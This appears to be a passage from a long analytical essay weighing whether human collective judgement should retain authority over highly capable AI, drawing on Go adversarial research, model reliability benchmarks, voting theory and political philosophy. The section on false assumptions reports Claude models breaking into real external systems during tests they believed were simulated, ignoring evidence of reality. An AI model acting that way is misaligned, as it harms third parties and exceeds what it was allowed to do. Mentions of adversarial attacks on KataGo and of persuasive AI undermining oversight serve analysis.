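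- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, then won 81 per cent of games, though it did worse when the defender searched further ahead.
- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network. It fell for the ring attack as well.

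Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. The defences made attacks harder, but the strongest KataGo network they tested, from May 2024, still lost 56 per cent of games to a new attacker while searching 65,536 positions a move.

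KataGo remains well ahead of every human player in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo in July 2026 and won the next two. But Shin had a two-stone head start and extra time. He seems to have won by playing well, not by using the ring trick.

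This gives some support to the third premise. A person who stepped in only when a ring of KataGo's stones was in danger would improve its play, although someone who kept overruling it would make it weaker, as with a chess engine. People and AI can therefore complement each other even at a task where the AI is far better than any person.

However, people understood the weakness only after a program trained to look for weaknesses had found it. The ring also rarely appears unless someone is aiming for it. A weakness like this matters most when an opponent has a reason to search for it, as a fraudster would if an AI ran a tax system, or a hostile state would if an AI ran an army.

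### Right once and right every time

Language models make mistakes on easy questions even without an opponent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, in 136 families of four close variants. For one question, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those at the front with no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. Under a stricter measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each. The same five models passed 86 per cent of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 per cent.

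Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in daily use. They are more useful for showing what kind of errors remain. A model that failed at random 3 per cent of the time would have only a $0.97^{16}$, or about 61 per cent, chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. The best models did much better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, so asking the same model again would never expose those errors.

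Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time sounds dependable, but if its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

To have a 99 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, it would need to get about 99.999 per cent of steps right. Real tasks can allow a lower success rate per step, because errors cluster and many of them do no lasting harm. If a check catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes as they happen, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake rises from 37 to 90 per cent. This is a strong reason to have checks, but a test suite or another AI could do the checking instead of a person.

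The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than AI. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each family to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools. Individually, they got 90.8 per cent right, less than the best models did on a single try. Nobody tested people four times on all the variants. If their errors were independent, someone with that success rate would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21 per cent of the time.

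People and models fail at different things. Across 19 types of question, the ones harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas, and about 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Three out of four people who answered a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

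The third premise depends on differences like these. A checker who makes the same mistakes as the AI won't catch them, so a second copy of the model may be a poor substitute for a person. But these particular gaps may not last, so an argument for permanent human judgement can't rest on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 83 per cent on the strict test and its successor scored 92, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 50 to 74 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

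### False assumptions and wrong goals

An AI can also carry out a task skilfully on the basis of a false assumption. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to discount or misinterpret considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of their task.

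Greater ability may not cure this kind of error. A system that reasons better should notice false assumptions more easily, but it may also be better at explaining away the evidence against them. Anthropic did find that biased reasoning had generally decreased in its newer models, though it could not identify a single cause of the original problem.

These errors began with a human mistake, a misconfiguration, and people caught them late and with difficulty. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed anything so serious. Its first search of old transcripts, which used AI, found three incidents but missed a fourth from January, which staff identified in August. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about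 their own beliefs.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a good check might be a fresh look at the evidence, even if no person is involved. Separate instances of one of the models were given individual pieces of the evidence without the long history that led up to them, and were much more likely to recognise a real system.

An AI with mistaken goals can do something terrible even when all its facts are right. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a machine's decisions "may be ineffably stupid" to an ordinary person if its goals don't match human values, however accurate its picture of the world. Suppose a city tells an AI to reduce the number of reported burglaries, and it makes burglaries very hard to report. A more intelligent system would be better at preventing reports, so the harm can grow with ability. Residents have to find out what the AI has done,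 but they don't have to be cleverer than it to object, because they know they wanted fewer burglaries rather than fewer reports.

It would be better to prove in advance that an AI will not behave in such ways. Some researchers have argued from Rice's theorem that no general method could do this. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what that program computes has a given non-trivial property. Fox argues that the theorem doesn't apply to all the traits people want in a machine, such as being moral or staying contained, so such proofs may still be possible. But he calls certainty "a tremendously high bar". A proof would need a precise statement of what people want, and nobody has written one.

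### When a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one

Supporters of giving AI more authority can accept all this and reply that people make errors too. A patient who learns that the best surgeon loses one patient in a hundred has no reason to choose a surgeon who loses five. People also make errors when they step in to correct a machine. When Knight Capital's program went wrong, staff removed new software from the servers where it was working properly. This made the losses worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

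Let $e$ be the share of an AI's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that human reviewers put right, and $f$ the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > f\,(1 - e)$$

If an AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers fix half of its errors, they reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than about one in 18 of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, that limit falls to one in 2,000. So as AI improves, reviewers who are just as good as before at spotting errors can start to do more harm than good.

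This formula counts all errors equally. If reviewers can pause an action instead of replacing it, a false alarm may only cause a delay, and stopping a thousand harmless actions can be worthwhile if it prevents one disaster. That is a good argument for a human veto over launching missiles. The argument is weaker for decisions where delay is dangerous, such as how to respond to an epidemic.

Yudkowsky calls an AI *efficient* relative to an observer, in a given field, if the observer can't predict its errors. Such an AI might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but you could not say in advance whether its figure was too high or too low. Share prices are roughly like this, since some of them are wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say which. If you know that an estimate is probably wrong but not in which direction, you can't expect to improve it by changing it. The fact that an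 AI makes mistakes is therefore not enough to justify overruling it.

Efficiency depends on the observer and the field. KataGo is not efficient relative to an amateur who has learned the ring trick, and today's language models are not efficient relative to someone who can count mugs. An AI might be efficient relative to every individual and still make errors that a well-equipped organisation could predict. Efficiency is also hard to establish. Before 2022, amateurs had no known way to predict KataGo's worst mistakes, although it was already prone to them. A long record without predictable errors may only mean that nobody has tested the system in the situations where it fails.

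People might respond to unpredictable errors with caution, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry several times the expected load. But an efficient AI that shared their goals would recommend the right amount of caution itself. The shared goals matter because Yudkowsky defines efficiency in actions by the AI's own goals. Judged by those goals, an efficient AI's plan is at least as good as any plan the observer can think of. If the goals are wrong, the AI's efficiency makes things worse, and people can know which way it is going wrong.

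Catching an error can also be much easier than avoiding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors of 2^67 − 1, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in an afternoon, so even an AI far better than people at factoring could not fool them about the result. Other answers are harder to check. Judging a move in Go is about as hard as choosing one, and the only sure way to judge a thirty-year pension plan may be to wait thirty years. Asking the AI to explain its plan is not a safe substitute for checking it, because an AI that can out-argue elite debaters could also make a bad plan sound convincing.

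Between those extremes, critics have an advantage because they need to find only one serious flaw to show that a plan is bad, while its author has to avoid them all. A nurse who knows that a hospital's back-up generator doesn't work can show that an emergency plan relying on it is flawed, even if she couldn't write a better one. Whether such flaws remain for people to find depends on what the AI already knows.

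The argument from error therefore depends almost entirely on its third premise, which is weakest in the cases where critics need it most. A computer can often do the checking when it is easy, as with proofs, but when it is hard, as with most policy, people may be no better than the AI at telling a good decision from a bad one.

Even where people can catch a very capable AI's errors, this usually doesn't show that collective political judgement is needed. One attentive person can notice that a ring of stones is under threat, and a few competent engineers can notice that a test machine has internet access. Elections let people remove a ruler after a mistake nobody foresaw, but that gives them power over the ruler without helping them catch the mistake. The argument from error would support decisions by the public as a whole only if people together knew something that neither the AI nor its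 inspectors could find out without them.

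## What collective human judgement might know that an AI does not

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that people collectively hold knowledge that a central authority may not have, though he was writing about planned economies, not AI. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But a lot of useful knowledge concerns passing local circumstances, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock of parts or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is spread across millions of people and changes every day. A central board has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision, and should be able to learn from prices what they need to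 know about everywhere else.

This is an argument for markets, in which people decide separately, and it supports elections and parliaments only by extension. A council that wants to close a footbridge may have counted the people who cross it without knowing that some are taking children to school by the only route that avoids a dangerous road. The council could learn this at a public meeting, but an AI could also learn it by reading the minutes.

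### Whether an AI could collect it

Some socialist economists expected computers to overcome Hayek's objection to central planning. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts Oskar Lange's claim that a computer could solve the market's equations in less than half a second. But Hayek's main objection was that somebody first has to supply the numbers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is changing that too, because it can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. They cite an early example from the 1980s, when the head office of Mrs Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

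Their economic model has a head office and $N$ local managers, one for each outlet. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can travel, central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without head office. $K$ is the number of outlets whose information head office can process. Suppose there are 100 outlets and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If head office can process only 20 of them, $\lambda$ has to be above 6. If AI lets it process all 100, $\lambda$ only has to be above about 1.2. But if the managers can't pass on their knowledge to head office, they should keep control, as Hayek thought.

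Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still have an advantage in rare situations with little data, in reading faces and voices, and in cases where someone's tastes are very unusual, but they expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also travel outwards from the centre. A restaurant owner with a good AI can forecast demand as well as a chain's head office, and so has less need of one. So even if AI makes local knowledge easy to collect, one central system won't necessarily make all the decisions.

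Hayek later made a stronger argument, which better data collection doesn't answer. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, he described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown, just as people hold a race because they don't already know who will win. He thought much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities. They couldn't list this knowledge for a government agency, and they can use it only once they learn from prices what is in demand. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as with its use.

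The Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979 anyway, and it was a huge success. The institute argues that better surveys could not have led Sony to the Walkman, since the product helped create the demand for it. This proves less than the institute thinks, because Morita foresaw the demand, and an AI might have too. But he couldn't be sure he was right until people bought it.

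The economist James Buchanan went further in *Readers' Forum, Comments on 'The Tradition of Spontaneous Order' by Norman Barry* (1982), a set of comments with David Gordon and Israel Kirzner. He argued that people don't know what they will choose in a market until they enter it, so even an all-knowing designer couldn't know, unless people have no free will. That doesn't follow, because a waiter may know what a regular customer will order before the customer has opened the menu. New kinds of choices are harder to predict, though, and Helbing similarly argues that patterns in past data are usually a poor guide to sudden shifts in societies. Researchers have only begun to test any of this. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares different ways of organising a planned economy, but concedes that its experiment doesn't yet include a problem of discovery.

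Something similar happens in politics. People who have never thought about a bus route start thinking about it when the council proposes to close it. An AI in charge of buses would need to hear their objections. It could consult them without giving them a vote, but people make more effort to find things out when what they learn may change the result. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager who owns her shop has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes than one who doesn't. Residents whom an AI always ignored might stop coming to meetings, and the AI would then lose their information. This is a good reason to give people enough power that their objections succeed fairly often, even if they don't make the final decision.

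### Majorities and shared errors

People with no special knowledge can still be right more often together than separately. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed this in 1785 for votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, and the chance of that is

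$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If three people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

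Condorcet's theorem applies to machines as well as people, and a company can run thousands of copies of an AI. But the theorem requires independent errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The effect is easiest to calculate for averaged estimates, such as guesses at next year's unemployment rate. If $n$ estimators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is as good as the average of

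$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimators. For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,000 divided by 500.5, or about two. A million copies would still be worth only about two. The copies may be very useful for sharing out a large job, but they add little as second opinions.

Asking different companies' models helps less than one might hope, because developers train them on much the same text by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This could change if developers made models that differ more, for instance by training them on different records.

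People's errors aren't independent either. Voters watch the same news, belong to the same parties and copy their friends. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, review research on human groups and report that high correlation between members tends to make a group perform worse. Discussion can help people find better answers, but it can also make the group lose the independent information its members started with. One remedy they describe is to ask people both what they think and what they expect most others to think. An answer that is more popular than people expected may reflect knowledge that the majority lacks. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, even a billion people are together only about as accurate as ten independent judges. That correlation could rise if most voters asked the same chatbot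 for advice.

Human estimates can improve on an AI's even when the AI is more accurate than the crowd. Suppose one person's estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 and an AI's have a typical error of 8. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the average of 1,000 people has a typical error of about 6.4. If the errors of copies of the AI have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 1,000 copies has a typical error of about 5.7. The copies do better despite their higher correlation because each one is more accurate than a person. But if the crowd's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the best weighted average of the two has a typical error of only about 4.2.

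This is the best statistical case for keeping people involved, but it gets weaker as AI improves. If the crowd's typical error were ten times the AI's, combining their judgements would reduce the AI's error by only about half a per cent, and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors would remove that gain.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Another reason the political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks large, varied groups decide well is that their members can build on one another's ideas. She uses the example of the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and another notices the marks that spectacles have left on a witness's nose. Nobody could have said before the trial that the jury would need either contribution. Landemore concludes that a large assembly of ordinary citizens can be wiser than a small group of experts. She supports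 this with a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 and summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of how the theorem works. Four plans, A, B, C and D, are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. One planner can turn A into B and C into D, but can't improve B. Another can turn B into C but can't improve the others. If each plan is equally likely to be the starting point, the first planner ends up with 75 points on average and the second with about 69. But starting from A, the first planner gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of it. Together, the two planners get from A to B to C to D.

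The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. They assume that no problem-solver always finds the best answer alone, that wherever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. These assumptions immediately imply that all the solvers together beat any number of copies of the best one.

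Thompson also shows how odd the two groups in the theorem are. No employer chooses between groups like these. If there are six different solvers, with unlimited copies of each, the "diverse" group of fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six. The "able" group, the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks, will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same solver.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten randomly chosen search methods did better than the ten best. Thompson got the same result, but when she picked groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She thinks randomness, not diversity, explains the result. Other researchers have since defended the simulation. Romaniega objects that Hong and Page assume every solver agrees on how much each plan is worth, which matters more for politics than Thompson's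 objection does. He also proves a rival theorem, from assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability beats diversity.

The assumption about copies fits AI better than people. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm, set to paint a house, would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't. Copies of a language model are somewhere in between, since a developer can assign each one a different wall. Hong and Page therefore describe how people could help an AI that is better than any of them, but they don't show that people can. That depends on whether the AI gets stuck where people don't, as KataGo does with rings of stones.

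### Problems that data can't settle

Condorcet, Hong and Page all assume that a best answer exists before anyone looks for it. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that political problems usually have no such answer. People disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Even after they collect all the data and consult every expert, it may still not be clear what they should do. He argues that better computers won't change this, because the difficulty isn't a lack of information. A country could still hand its politics over to an AI, but he thinks it would get worse decisions.

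Part of this argument is out of date. Innerarity describes AI as following if-then rules and struggling with context, and contrasts it with a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures. Today's language models routinely deal with ambiguous requests and can suggest different ways to define a problem.

His point about disagreement doesn't depend on what AI can do. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han give the example of the algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. They took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. Medical data can show how many years of life a transplant will probably give each patient, but not whether those years should count for more than the years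 someone has already spent waiting.

But if nothing settles the answer in advance, people don't know it either, and an AI that chooses differently hasn't made a mistake. So Innerarity has a better argument for people's right to make these choices than for their skill at making them. His argument bears on the quality of decisions only if a good decision has to match what people come to want while deciding.

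Farrell and Han think that people do develop their wants in this way, though more through organising and bargaining than through calm debate. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they use *public* to mean people who recognise a shared problem and act together on it. They doubt that randomly selected citizens who meet, deliberate and go home can replace lasting groups such as parties and social movements, in which people learn what they have in common and how to compromise. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of Islamic centres, churches, rural organisers, childcare providers and others. In 2023 it was part of a wider alliance that got a large package of social legislation passed despite a one-vote majority in the state senate.

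People in alliances like this accept compromises partly because they expect to bargain again. An AI might have proposed the same package, or a better one, on the first day, but people who hadn't negotiated it themselves might not have stood by it when others attacked it. How much this matters will vary, because people also follow many rules they had no part in making, such as which side of the road to drive on.

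### Machine substitutes for taking part

An AI might be able to learn what people want and object to without elections or meetings. For example, every citizen could have a bot that votes or negotiates for them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can stand in for someone. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. If you gave the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions the second time, your bot would get 68 per cent of all the questions right. These were mostly familiar survey questions, so the bots might do worse on an issue that people haven't thought about.

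Errors that all go the same way would be especially dangerous here. If 51 per cent of a million voters support a proposal and their bots misread a random 10 per cent of the voters, the proposal still gets about 50.8 per cent and passes. But if the bots all run on one model that is biased against the proposal, misreading just 2 per cent of its supporters is enough to defeat it.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes a more modest plan in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026). Despite the name, it doesn't require an AI that passes the individual, expert or combined threshold. Hall wants tools that help citizens and officials understand politics, weigh trade-offs and contest power. A personal bot could follow council meetings, point out decisions that affect its owner, suggest how to vote, and perhaps help make policy under human supervision.

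Hall's own tests show how unreliable such bots can be. Small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse a bot's advice on how to vote. Bots given dull, repetitive work were more likely to start expressing Marxist grievances, whatever their owners' politics. When Hall asked a group of bots to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they got almost nothing done. He thinks better design can solve these problems. Companies would also control the systems the bots run on, so a bot might not help its owner complain about the company that made it. Hall accepts that many political problems come from conflicts of values, which no amount of intelligence can resolve.

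AI can also help people deliberate. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings to choose a statement, though Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some flaw. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system wrote a new version.

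The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues found much the same in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population. But the researchers measured whether participants agreed, not whether they reached a better decision. Farrell and Han call the machine genuinely new, but want researchers to also study it in lasting groups with conflicting interests.

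Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried AI on a larger scale in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's proposals, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise about 4,000 of the proposals. The residents supplied the ideas and the votes, as the British participants had supplied the opinions and the criticisms. The Habermas Machine already predicts how people will rank statements, so a designer might be tempted to build a later system that predicts their criticisms too, without asking them anything.

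In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky took this idea close to its limit by proposing that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. If you reach for a glass of water without knowing that it contains poison, your extrapolated volition is not to drink it. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this as a goal for the first powerful AI, because its builders would have to be extremely confident that they could make it pursue such a complicated aim.

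This is the only one of these substitutes that could, in principle, work without participation. The AI would need to know a great deal about people, but nobody would have to vote, object or attend a meeting. However, there may be more than one way to extrapolate. Suppose a woman would become a vegetarian if she read about animal suffering first and farmers' livelihoods second, but not if she read about them in the reverse order. Then "what she would want if she knew more" has no single answer, unless the order stops mattering once she has learned enough, and nobody knows whether it does. The problem is worse for groups, because what the members of ISAIAH want depends partly on whom they have bargained with.

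People could check the AI's extrapolation by reading the result and deciding whether to accept it. But a persuasive AI could talk many of them into accepting a bad one, so they would first need to discuss it among themselves, without the AI's help.

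## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to decide

Suppose an AI overcame all these difficulties. It learns what people want without talking them into anything, it forecasts better than anyone, and its policies leave people healthier and richer than any elected government's would. It would then have passed the expert threshold in politics and outperformed organised humanity in that field. Many philosophers hold that people should still make the final decisions. They give several reasons, some of which are harder to defend when the AI is this good.

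### A majority that goes round in a circle

A town has enough money for a clinic (A), a bus line (B) or a flood wall (C). Its three voters rank the projects differently.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer the clinic to the buses, so the clinic wins that vote two to one. By the same margin, the buses beat the wall with votes from Ana and Ben, and the wall beats the clinic with votes from Ben and Cleo. Whatever the town builds, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. If the town votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can get any result. If the first vote is between the buses and the wall, the buses win and then lose to the clinic. If the first vote is between the clinic and the buses, the clinic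 wins and then loses to the wall.

An AI that could read all three minds would find these rankings, and it would still need a rule for combining them. The economist Kenneth Arrow examined such rules in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He wanted a rule that would turn any rankings the voters might have into a ranking for the group, without cycles, and that would meet three conditions:

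- If everyone prefers one option to another, it comes higher in the group's ranking.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter always gets their way, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this for two or more voters and three or more options. Majority voting on each pair meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second never produces a cycle, but the result between A and B can depend on where voters rank C. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the two voters move C to last place, their ranking becomes BAC and A wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed the order in which they rank A and B.

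Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that compare one person's gains with another's. An AI might be able to measure those gains. Suppose it finds that the clinic would improve three residents' lives by 9, 9 and 1, and the flood wall would improve each life by 5. The clinic does more good in total, 19 against 15, but the wall does more for the resident who gains least. Even exact figures wouldn't settle whether to go by the total or by the person who gains least. Someone has to choose, and the choice is political because it determines whose claims take priority.

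None of this gives people an advantage over the AI. The same theorem applies to parliaments and electorates, and every country votes by a method with known flaws. An AI might be fairer than a committee chair who fixes the order of votes. It could also clear up disagreements that come from factual mistakes, which would leave less to weigh. But it couldn't honestly call the rest of its work calculation. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains that people in the AI industry treat alignment, meaning getting AI to do what humans want, as a technical problem rather than a political one. The three voters in the town, for example, have no single collective preference for an AI to follow.

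### Why an expert isn't a boss

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to govern. Similarly, a neighbour who knows far more than you about nutrition has no right to control what you eat. Estlund calls the mistaken step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks a claim to rule needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that any proposed class of wise rulers will fail this test. For example, someone could reasonably suspect that highly educated people share biases that nobody has identified yet.

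Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but nobody wants to be governed that way. He holds that democracy has authority partly because it does better than chance, so he can't ignore an AI that does better still, and has to argue that reasonable people could reject its claim to rule. A long public record might remove every reasonable doubt about how the AI handles floods and epidemics. It could hardly do so for the choice between the clinic and the wall, because there is no agreed way to score that decision.

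Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on Joseph Raz to describe a narrower way in which rule by AI could be legitimate. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at acting on the reasons they already have. A driver can follow a satnav on these terms without knowing how it works, because the driver can tell whether it usually finds a good route. Rost objects that people might be unable to judge the record of an AI far more capable than they are. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would say this exception covers choosing a husband or wife, but philosophers disagree about whether it covers governing a country.

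Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, tests the main defences of democracy against an imaginary AI ruler he calls the algocrat. It has read everything ever digitised. It knows what citizens want but doesn't have to give it to them, because it follows its own judgement of justice and the common good. Many people might welcome something like it. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans and over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons.

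If democracy is valuable only for its results, the algocrat's better results remove the case for it. Other philosophers value democracy because it keeps some people from ranking above others. Lechterman thinks this defence may fail too, since the algocrat is not a person, doesn't live among us and takes no privileges.

He may be conceding too much. Somebody would own the algocrat's data centres and decide when to update it, and those people would rank above everyone else. Even without human masters, the algocrat could do whatever it liked to anyone. Philip Pettit, whose work Rost also draws on, holds that people are free only if no one has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not that power is used, so a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree.

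Lechterman sees more promise in self-determination. People can recognise laws as their own if they had a voice in making them, but they might feel like strangers in a world that an AI had arranged, however well. He admits that many would accept that feeling in exchange for much less injustice. It is also unclear how far democracies now provide this benefit, since a voter who has been on the losing side for thirty years may not recognise the laws as her own either.

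The legal scholar John Danaher raised a more practical problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He used "algocracy" for any system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit people's part in them, which would include an automated benefits office. He worried more about decisions being too complicated for the people affected to understand than about secrecy, which a law can end. In his view, a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. He doubted that human reviewers could keep up as the algorithms improved.

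Rost applies a similar worry to superintelligence at the expert threshold and beyond. John Rawls held that governments must justify their power with reasons that all citizens can follow, which he called public reason. Rost argues that Rawls, Pettit and Raz all assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He checks an imaginary AI authority against six requirements and finds serious failures on four. Good institutions might fix two of these, by keeping the AI's remit narrow and by preparing society to cope if the AI failed. He thinks the other two, public reason and freedom from domination, would need new theory. He also warns that the usual safeguards would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI.

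Public reason may be less demanding than this suggests. It requires a justification that citizens can assess, which they can often do without following the thinking behind it. Most voters don't understand a central bank's models, but they can understand that it raised interest rates because prices were rising too fast. An AI could offer similar explanations, though people would also need a way to tell whether those were its real reasons.

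Central banks also have legitimate authority because a legislature gave them a task and can take it away. People could give an AI a great deal of authority on the same terms. Rost worries that the relationship would reverse, because the AI would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood the AI.

### What politics does for the people who take part

All these arguments treat politics as a way of reaching decisions. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* defends an older view, that politics mainly serves to make people into citizens. In ancient Athens the Assembly met about forty times a year, and the city drew the five hundred members of its Council by lot. A few professional administrators could have made the decisions faster. But Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, and the Athenians learned to govern in the same way,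 by doing it. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville thought American juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but he valued them because they taught people to take responsibility. He feared that a mild, far-sighted state that did everything for its people would turn them into "a flock of timid and industrious animals".

The institute argues that no AI can provide this training, because it consists of sharing responsibility for real consequences with others who have to live with them. But those consequences can include serious harm. The Athenian Assembly once voted to kill the men of the rebellious city of Mytilene, and changed its mind only the next day. People who would suffer from a worse decision can fairly ask why they should be harmed so that others can learn.

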